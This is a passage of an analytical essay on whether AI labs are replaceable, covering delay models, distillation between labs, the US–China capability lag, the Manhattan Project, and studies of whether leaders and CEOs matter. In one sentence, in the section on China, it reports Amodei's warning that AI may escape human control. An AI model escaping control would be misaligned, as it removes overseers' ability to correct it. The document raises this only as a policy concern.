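| 4 | 12 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 4.8 months | 5.3 months | 0.5 months |

The four-month delay is an average of very different outcomes. Each of four equal labs has a one in four chance of getting there first. If one withdraws, the world waits another 16 months on average for one of the other three if that lab would have been first, and no longer than it otherwise would have if not. A leader who stops can't know in advance which case applies, and even if the withdrawal turns out to have made no difference, it could have made one.

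The wait also depends on which lab stops. If a lab contributes a share *s* of the total rate of success, its withdrawal multiplies the wait by 1/(1 − *s*). Losing a lab that accounts for half of the total doubles the wait, while losing one that accounts for a tenth lengthens it by only 11%. This matches the contrast between OpenAI and Google in the record above.

In the model, the other labs carry on exactly as before, but a closure would affect them in at least two ways. The closed lab's researchers would get offers within days, its investors would look for somewhere else to put their capital, and cloud companies would rent its chips to someone else, all of which would shorten the delay. But the other labs learn from each release which methods work, so they would also lose a source of ideas, which would lengthen the delay.

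Both corrections fit into the same formula. The table's inputs are all invented. It starts with four labs, each with a rate of 0.25, and varies how much of the lost lab's effort reappears at its rivals and whether those rivals slow down by a fifth because they have less to learn from.

| Share of the lab's effort that moves to rivals | Delay if rivals keep their pace | Delay if rivals slow by a fifth |
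|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 1.7 months | 5.1 months |
| All | None | 3 months |

A lab that stops training but keeps its researchers and chips would delay the milestone more than one that shuts down and lets everyone go. Rivals might also voluntarily slow down partway, as in Gan's model, which would add to the delay.

The assumption of a constant success rate is also somewhat doubtful. It implies that any lab could reach the milestone tomorrow, whereas most AI progress accumulates. If progress toward the milestone is cumulative, the leader's withdrawal delays it by however long the second-place lab is behind, and any other lab's withdrawal causes no delay. The steady rise of Epoch AI's index fits this cumulative model better, while a sudden discovery, like the one that produced reasoning models, fits the constant-rate model better. With today's labs, both models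 predict a delay of a few months if the leader withdraws, but only the constant-rate model predicts a delay if another lab does.

### Why followers stay so close

The simple recipe Amodei described is also public in outline: train a very large neural network to predict text, then improve it by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Companies and universities published most of the basic methods.

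Even when a lab keeps the details to itself, others can often work them out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited information. Several labs also followed o1 with reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Much of what helps these labs is knowing that a method works, because a lab will put far more effort into it after a rival's success.

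Researchers carry the rest of the knowledge with them when they change jobs. Some move from richer labs to poorer ones, as some did from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others move the opposite way, and the richest labs can outbid everyone. In 2026 an early-career researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earned about twice as much as one at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. These moves therefore help the leading labs keep up with each other more reliably than they help other labs catch up.

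A lab can also buy computing power quickly if investors believe in the lab. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At an annual rate, that is about a ninetyfold increase in three years. If another lab's money became available, a company that can grow this fast could probably use much of it, though data centres and chips would take longer to arrive than the cash.

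How much computing power a frontier model needs is less clear than it used to be. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), outsiders had generally guessed too high, and much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms rather than more computing power alone. Older estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates, admittedly speculatively, that xAI used seven or eight times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher.

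McCandlish's figure supports replaceability in one respect, because if 10²⁶ operations are enough for a frontier model, many more organisations can afford to train one. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this very bad news for plans to slow the spread of AI by monitoring large computing clusters. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" of its models, so the largest may have used more.

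But if algorithms matter so much, a lab with better ones is harder to replace, at least until they leak. IT之家 also reported that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic also acts as though it has secrets worth keeping. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

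A lab can be expensive to run even if its final training run is cheap, because most of the computing power that AI companies pay for goes to experiments. Many of these fail, but they are how companies find better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the length of task that AI can complete grows in proportion to the growth in compute. McCandlish also stressed that compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

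A trailing lab benefits from waiting because the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). At that rate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's training compute would have to wait about 15 months to match the leader's current capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a much faster decline for labs that are catching up, between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, which would cut the wait to between seven and ten months. That estimate depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that were trained with unusually large amounts of compute for their results. Either way, the open-weight labs' actual lag of four to seven months is shorter. Growing budgets explain part of the difference, and these labs also get help from the leaders' own models.

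### Distillation, and who depends on whom

A follower can get help from a stronger model through distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and reasoning, and trains its own model to produce the same. This takes little data by the standards of the field. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to pass on many of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning skills, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models.

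Epoch AI guesses, from rather patchy evidence, that distillation lets a lab reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less compute. That would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage without removing it. The result also depends heavily on the size of the distilled model. On AIME, a mathematics competition test, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models can also do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind but worse on other tasks.

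Distillation requires another lab's model to learn from. A lab that stays four months behind by learning from Claude would not necessarily reach the next level four months after Anthropic stopped, because it would run out of better answers to copy and would have to run and pay for its own experiments. Epoch AI similarly argues that copying and distillation mainly help a lab catch up, and that only new methods or more compute would let it overtake. A short lag is therefore good evidence that others will soon have what the leader has now, but weaker evidence that they would have advanced as fast without the leader.

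The caution that fast followers are poor substitutes for a leader applies much less to the other companies at the top. Anthropic and OpenAI reached about the same score within days of each other in November 2026, which suggests that each could advance the frontier without the other.

A leader can also decide how much it helps its rivals. If it keeps its best model private, outsiders can't distil that model, though they may still hear what it can do. Progress that comes after the main training run is harder to protect. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the leaders' advantage is shrinking partly because so much improvement now comes from further tuning or from giving a finished model more computing time to answer. A lab can add those improvements to an open-weight model without training one from scratch.

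### Inventions that came twice, and some that never came

Older technologies also offer evidence about whether someone else would have made the same advances. *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus, natural selection and the telephone. The sociologist Robert Merton examined 264 such cases in 1961 and argued that even when a discovery had a single discoverer, others were usually close behind and dropped the work once they saw that somebody had published first. Merton still thought that great scientists mattered, because someone like the physicist Lord Kelvin made dozens of discoveries that it took dozens of other people to match.

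That supports the slogan's first premise, that others are able to do the work, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon they would do it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and nobody rediscovered them until 1900. Lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out everything that people could have found but didn't.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discovery to 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples would have no hand on them, even though 264 would have two or more. Frequent simultaneous discoveries therefore don't show that discoveries are inevitable. The case for inevitability is stronger for frontier labs, because they can see which advances are within reach and most of them are pursuing the same one.

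Some technologies go unused even when everyone knows about them. Scottish scientists announced the first sheep cloned from an adult cell, Dolly, in 1997, and Chinese scientists announced monkeys cloned by a similar technique in 2018. No one has shown that they have cloned a human baby, although many laboratories have had most of the skills to try for years. Similarly, no airline replaced Concorde's supersonic passenger flights when it retired in 2003, because they were expensive and noisy and few people would pay for them.

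These cases mostly challenge the second premise, that others are willing. A scientist who cloned a baby would gain some notoriety but few customers, and might go to prison. He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in China in 2018, was sentenced to three years. His case shows that a taboo doesn't stop everyone, but no rush of competitors followed him, because there was little to win.

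AI labs have a lot to gain. Laws and professional rules that applied to every clinic kept human cloning off the market. Without them, one doctor's refusal would probably have sent clients elsewhere. The comparison therefore supports rules for the whole AI industry, along the lines Karpf suggests, more than one company stopping alone.

### What a few months are worth

If another lab would take three to eight months to replace one that stopped, the slogan's "someone else will" is close to true about whether AI gets built but clearly false about when. How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI development is moving. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). At that pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months did before.

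Suppose a follower goes through the same stages as the leader, always four months later. If the leader improves by 14 points a year, it is about 5 points ahead. If AI then does enough of the research to make both labs four times as fast, the follower is still four months behind, but the gap grows to about 19 points. That is nearly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so the leader would have a different class of system from its nearest rival. Epoch AI also raised the possibility that a leading lab could pull away by running more copies of a better model on its own research, which would make the follower's delay longer than four months.

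Nobody has measured that kind of speed-up reliably. METR (2026) collected staff estimates that AI made them about two or four times as productive, and warned that both figures needed a great deal of caution. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as many lines of code, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive.

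With even a modest speed-up, a leader's withdrawal could have a large effect on who controlled the technology, though little effect on whether it arrived. Other labs would still build the system, perhaps only four months later, but the first to do so could have a much larger advantage over the rest than any lab has now.

How people used the delay would also matter more. AI can speed up safety research too, so four months of work with strong models might achieve what used to take most of a year. A lab that stopped training but kept its researchers, chips and best model could do that work itself and publish the results for its rivals to use. If it closed instead, the remaining labs would hire its staff and decide whether to do that work.

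## Does the rivalry with China make restraint pointless?

If an American lab stopped, the company best placed to take over its work would usually be another American lab. US officials worry more about what Chinese labs would do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued on 8 September 2026 that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, adding, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters," according to Axios. President Trump said that month that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

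Amodei gives the fullest reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he predicts that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If those projects avoided disaster, he says, China could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Unlike Bessent, Amodei still leaves room to slow down, but by no more than the democracies' lead. On his view, how much restraint is safe depends on how big that lead is and what sustains it.

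### Four to nine months

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, still scored about two points below OpenAI's o3, released that April.

Government evaluators found similar gaps in 2026. In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) then tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and found it about as capable overall as a six-month-old OpenAI model. In cybersecurity, it matched a four-month-old Anthropic model. The cybersecurity gap has narrowed, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The institute measured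 a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and more recently estimated four to seven months.

In July 2026, some people thought America had lost its lead in AI because Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites (Axios, *China just erased America's AI lead*, 2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The second result bears more directly on Bessent's fear, since cyberattacks are one way a lead in AI could become a military advantage.

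Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese models as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. A percentage of a test score depends on where the scale starts and can't be read as a length of time. On Epoch AI's index, for example, seven months of progress came to only about 5% of the top score in mid-2026.

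Even estimates of China's lag in months depend on the method. Labs release models at intervals, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so comparing it with the next higher-scoring American model gives a different lag from comparing it with the next lower-scoring one (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In the most recent forecast, from late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. Four to nine months is a fair range, and seven is a reasonable working figure.

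### Chips, and help from the leaders

The United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end computing power for AI and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Tarun Chhabra (2025) of Anthropic told the Senate that, of the factors America controls, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools could do the most to let China close the gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its competitors, but people without that interest make similar arguments.

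74 to 14 is a little over five to one. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, a fivefold disadvantage in computing power means a lag of about 11 months. This estimate is rough, because national totals include chips that serve customers instead of training models. The actual lag is shorter, even though the richest Chinese companies also spend less. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. That averages about $18 billion a year, less than half the annual rate at which Anthropic was spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026.

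Chinese developers have several ways to make up the difference. They smuggle chips and rent computers abroad, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), and they train on the answers of American models. Domestic chips are also improving. Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese hardware, and that within weeks it was among the three most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter. Popularity on a marketplace partly reflects price, so this doesn't show that LongCat is at the frontier, but it does suggest that export controls can't hold Chinese labs back indefinitely.

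If Chinese labs stay close partly by learning from American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too. mtslive, in *America First*, makes this argument about open models from the rest of the world and calls it speculation. If the argument holds for Chinese labs, it would loosen Amodei's limit considerably. Let *L* be the lead, in months of progress at the normal pace. Suppose that for each month of progress American labs give up, Chinese labs lose *k* months because they have less to copy. Each month given up then shortens the lead by 1 − *k* months, so the Americans can give up *L*/(1 − *k*) months before the Chinese catch up.

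With a lead of seven months and *k* at zero, the total is seven months, which is Amodei's limit. If *k* is one half, the total is 14 months. But *k* could be negative, because the Chinese government might see an opportunity and invest heavily. If *k* is −0.4, the total falls to five months. Nobody has measured *k*, and it probably changes over time, since a lab that has almost caught up has less left to copy.

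### Whose lead is it?

Bessent and Amodei are both talking about a slowdown by the whole American industry. If Anthropic alone had stopped in November 2026, OpenAI would still have had a model about as good, and the American lead over China would have been almost the same. A lab leader therefore can't easily claim both that another American lab would take its place within weeks and that its stopping would let China win.

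The second claim becomes more plausible as more labs stop. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both withdrawn in August 2026, most of the American lead would have disappeared, because the other American labs were then roughly level with the best Chinese ones. Anthropic's departure alone could also weaken the US more slowly, by leaving OpenAI with less competition, but that danger is much less urgent than the one Bessent described.

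### What Chinese companies and the state are aiming for

In most accounts, the two countries have different priorities. American labs have bet on expensive frontier models, while China has focused on open development and rapid deployment, according to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report from a commission that advises the US Congress. China's "AI Plus" programme promotes the use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Gul also contrasts American attempts to build AGI with China's interest in practical uses. Gul adds that dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, so China would remain at the frontier even if one or two failed.

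But not all the companies share the state's priorities. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary goal, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the same of his firm. Chinese security agencies also want AI for military purposes. And even if China only wants good factory software, it may end up with very powerful AI if its labs continue to trail American labs by seven months.

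That possibility supports Amodei's concern better than Bessent's. Chinese labs could reach AGI soon after the Americans do even if they aren't racing towards it. But to pull ahead, they would have to find new methods or get much more computing power, and a state interested mainly in deployment has less reason to fund either.

### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

After Amodei, Altman and Musk all spoke in favour of slowing down in September 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing compared the calls to a Cold War playbook, TechRadar reported. Amodei's essay had described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world, so Guo may have been objecting to that more than to a slower pace. He didn't say whether China would accept a limit that also bound the United States.

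Less than two weeks later, Xi Jinping visited Washington. Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements were nearly identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text had "AI". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

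On 10 November, Bessent said the U.S.-China AI talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge of them (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the planned AI incident channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

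None of this slows AI development. A hotline can help two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but both can still build as fast as they like. But the talks weaken the assumption that no agreement with China is possible. The minister who in September treated China's refusal to pause as a settled fact was, by November, describing negotiations about safety testing.

### Can talk of a race create one?

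Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks American leaders have misdescribed China. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he found little evidence that the Chinese state was racing to build AGI or superintelligence, and warned that acting as though it were could start such a race. In a stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, both will build if each believes the other is racing.

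Talk of a race is also useful to people who want fewer rules. A critique by legal scholars in Lawfare collected examples. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without "European style regulations", and lobbyists called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws important to the race. Their interest in fewer rules is a reason to check the claim before relying on it, though it doesn't make them wrong about China.

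Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never explains what it means to lead. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories and vehicles. Drones also need minerals, assembly lines and trained soldiers as well as software. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other, such as breaking into weapons systems that the other side can't defend.

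China is already ahead by some measures. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that people downloaded Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models three billion times in six months. Leavy fears that Amodei's safeguards would prevent American companies from releasing competing open models, because nobody can recall a model that anyone can download. This is a real drawback of some safety rules, but it concerns which country's models the world uses, and a frontier lab could slow its training without making it worse.

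Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey the Chinese government. The contradiction is only partial, since Amodei mentions both possibilities. Still, a lead over China is valuable if the main danger is that China will control powerful AI, and less valuable if the main danger is that nobody will.

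A large lead could even provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei wants a buffer to allow time for careful work, but Beijing could see that time as its last chance to act.

The usual reply to all these critics is that nobody can verify intentions. Chinese leaders may mean what they say about practical uses, but they could change their minds, and a secret project would look much like an ordinary data centre. The consequences of misjudging them could also be severe. In Grace's stag hunt, a player has to be very sure the other will hold off before doing the same, and speeches aren't enough to make anyone that sure.

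Capabilities are easier to check than intentions. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. Because many Chinese labs publish their models for anyone to download, American officials can follow their progress more closely than they could follow most past weapons programmes. However, unreleased models and much of the computing power behind them remain hidden. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, therefore proposes that the two governments use their dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance.

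### The German bomb that wasn't coming

Fear of a rival's secret project has led people to build a dangerous technology before. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the atom, in Berlin. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and, after occupying Czechoslovakia, controlled that country's uranium mines. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that the Germans might be working on a bomb. Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, had fled the Nazis and joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first.

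They were right that Germany had a nuclear project but wrong about its size, and for most of the war the Americans had almost no competition. In 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. Perhaps a hundred scientists carried on, and they never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost around $2 billion.

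Only in November 1944 did American investigators following the Allied armies through Europe find papers, in Strasbourg, showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By then, the American bomb project had momentum and other purposes. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, later recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say in March 1944 that its real aim was to subdue the Soviets.

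Joseph Rotblat had joined the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he heard in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned theirs, he asked to leave, and he left by the end of the year. He is the only scientist known to have left the project for that reason. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Americans tested a bomb in July, and in August they dropped two on Japan.

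The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but it lasted nearly three years longer than the evidence for it, partly because the Americans made no large effort to check until late 1943. When they learned they were wrong, very little changed. A project that starts as insurance against a rival acquires staff, budgets and new uses, and its leaders may no longer need the original reason to continue. The race also spread to the Soviet Union, where in 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

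The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison for AI. Its scientists were mistaken about how much Germany was doing. China's labs are close behind and fairly visible, so the mistake Ó hÉigeartaigh describes would be about what the Chinese state wants. But it would be as hard to correct, because American labs have investors and customers who would want them to continue even if China stopped.

Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the schedule, which fits the slogan. But he was one physicist among thousands, and he agreed to hide his real reason from his colleagues and say he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case can't show what would have happened if he had argued openly for stopping. It also can't show what would have happened if Groves or the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, had left, and an AI lab leader's position is closer to theirs than to Rotblat's.

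### How much room the argument leaves

For anyone who believes that a Chinese lead would be very dangerous, the evidence rules out a long halt by all the leading American labs while China carries on. With a seven-month American lead, a one-year halt would let Chinese labs catch up unless it also set them back by more than five months. A leader who campaigns for a halt that long has to explain how China would join it, or why the danger from AI itself is greater than the danger from China.

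Short delays would reduce the American lead over China only slightly. If every American lab spent an extra month testing each model before release, while continuing to train the next one, the public lead would shrink by one month in total, not by a month with every model. The labs' internal lead, which matters more for military purposes, might not shrink at all. If only one lab did this and another American lab was level with it, even the public lead would hardly change.

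A leading lab can also extend its lead by protecting its models and methods from theft and by limiting what its followers can copy. The company could use the extra time to work more carefully, although nothing guarantees that it would.

Finally, Bessent's argument depends on China refusing to pause, and a lab leader can try to change that. The third step of Amodei's plan is for democratic governments to seek as much coordination with authoritarian ones as possible, while taking seriously how hard compliance is to verify. Only governments can make such an agreement, but labs can develop ways to verify it, open their data centres to trial inspections, and tell officials they would accept the limits.

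## What does research on companies and governments say about whether leaders matter?

Social scientists can see how a country or company did under the leader it had, but not how it would have done under someone else. Comparing successful leaders with unsuccessful ones doesn't solve this problem, because countries and companies don't pick leaders at random, and results affect who stays. American voters are less likely to re-elect a president during a recession, and coups are less common when an economy is growing quickly. So when a leader has a long and prosperous record, it's hard to tell whether the leader produced the prosperity or stayed in office because of it.

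Ideally, researchers would remove leaders at random and watch what changed. Illness and accidents sometimes do this for them.

### When a national leader dies

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) covers 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, 105 of whom died in office. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinations, because trouble in a country can provoke one, and kept the deaths from illness and accident. They had enough data on economic growth for 57 of those deaths, and checked that growth did not predict their timing.

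For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies anyway, so they tested whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times in the same country, and found that it did. If leaders made no difference, a result this strong would turn up less than 2% of the time on one of their tests and about 6% on the other. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds 1.5 percentage points to growth every year. An economy that grows at 3.5% a year instead of 2% is about 16% larger after a decade.

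On average, growth did not change after a leader's death, because some countries had lost a good leader and others a bad one. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year after him. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Any one of these changes could be a coincidence, so the test pools all 57 deaths.

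Autocrats accounted for most of the effect. Among the 29 who died, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Autocrats also mattered more where no political parties existed, though only nine of the deaths were in that group. Jones and Olken concluded that leaders matter when institutions are weak.

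Their test compares each leader with the actual successor, which is the right comparison for replaceability. But a result of "no effect" can mean either that leaders have no power or that successors resemble the leaders they replace. Suppose leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation σ, and the correlation between a leader's effect and the successor's is ρ. The typical gap between the two is then σ√(2(1 − ρ)). If σ is 2 percentage points and the correlation is zero, the typical gap is 2.8 points. If the correlation is 0.9, the gap falls to 0.9 points, even though leaders affect growth just as much. Democratic leaders may therefore have real influence but similar successors.

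Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, checked the finding with a method that uses every leader instead of only those who died. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders had served, keeping the length of each term, and repeated this 1,000 times. The real order explained growth better than all but three of the shuffled ones, which would be unlikely if leaders didn't matter. The effect was again about 1.5 points. They found little sign of an effect in stable democracies.

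Researchers still dispute whether autocrats matter more than democrats. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution to growth and found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a statistically significant effect. Few leaders of either kind did, and a country's average growth during a leader's time in office was a very poor guide to the leader's contribution. So there is fairly strong evidence that some national leaders matter, but it rarely identifies which ones.

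### When a chief executive falls ill or dies

Chief executives die in office too rarely to allow many studies like this one, but hospital stays are more common. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, used data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to compare each firm's results when its chief executive was in hospital with its results when the same person was at work. Comparing each firm with itself rules out the possibility that any difference arises simply because good companies hire good managers.

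Profitability and investment fell when the chief executive was away, while the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. The declines were larger in growing companies, family-controlled companies and industries that depend on highly skilled people. AI labs are growing quickly and depend heavily on skilled researchers, which might suggest that their leaders matter a great deal.

However, most of the Danish companies were small or medium-sized, and a hospital stay takes a leader away temporarily rather than replacing them with a new one. The study therefore measures how much a company needs somebody in charge more than how much it needs that particular person.

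Deaths are more informative because a successor takes over. Bennedsen and colleagues (2010) found that company performance declined after the deaths of chief executives but not after those of board members. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, looked at how share prices moved when a chief executive died. The change reflects how investors rated the chief executive compared with the replacement they expected. Share prices tended to rise when old chief executives died, and the market's reactions predicted the companies' later performance. Jenter and colleagues concluded that chief executives are important but that many of them reduce the value of their companies. A company may therefore find it easy to replace its leader with someone better, even if it would struggle to find an equivalent.

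### How much of a company's profit is due to its chief executive?

Most research on this question uses variance decomposition, rather than deaths or illness. This method divides up the differences in profit among many companies over many years. Researchers first work out how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, since a recession hurts almost everyone, and then do the same for the industry and the company. If a company's profits still differ systematically from one chief executive to the next, they call that difference the "CEO effect". A typical study cited by Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, attributed 3.6% of the variation to the year, 11.8% to the industry, 19.1% to the company and 13.4% to the chief executive. Just over half remained unexplained.

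The sociologists Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor started this line of research in 1972 with a study of 167 large American companies. They attributed roughly 15% of the variation in profit margins to chief executives, less than to either the industry or the company. Many readers took this as evidence that leaders were overrated. Most later estimates of the share due to chief executives have also been near 15%.

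Fitza argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that most of the apparent CEO effect was luck. He first found a typical CEO effect of 17.7% in American company data. Then he replaced every company's profits with random numbers and ran the same analysis 100 times. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, but they still appeared to explain 13.3% of the variation. After allowing for this, Fitza put the part of the CEO effect that clearly exceeded chance at 3.9% to 5%.

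Simple arithmetic predicts the random result. If thousands of people each roll a die a few times, some will have higher averages than others, and an analysis that gives each person a separate category will "explain" part of the variation. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 20,348 annual results from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. Separating the chief executives as well as the companies adds 2,228 categories. With random data, each extra category explains about one part in 20,347 of the variation, so together they should explain 11%, which is what Quigley and Graffin found when they repeated Fitza's test.

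| Method | CEO effect in real profits | CEO effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's repeat of it | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The repeat, adjusted for the number of categories | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin's preferred method | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Quigley and Graffin objected that Fitza should not have subtracted one figure from the other. A standard adjustment for the number of categories removes the whole effect from the random data but leaves 13% in the real data, because luck accounts for all the variation in random numbers but only part of the variation in real profits. They preferred multilevel modelling, a method designed for data in which chief executives are grouped within companies and companies within industries. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8%.

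Quigley and Graffin are right about the arithmetic, but their adjustment deals with luck that changes every year, and some luck lasts for a chief executive's whole tenure. For example, Mary Barra took over General Motors just before a huge recall of faulty ignition switches, a problem her predecessors had left. Quigley and Graffin admit that their method would count such events as part of the CEO effect, but suggest that good and bad luck would cancel out over a large number of chief executives.

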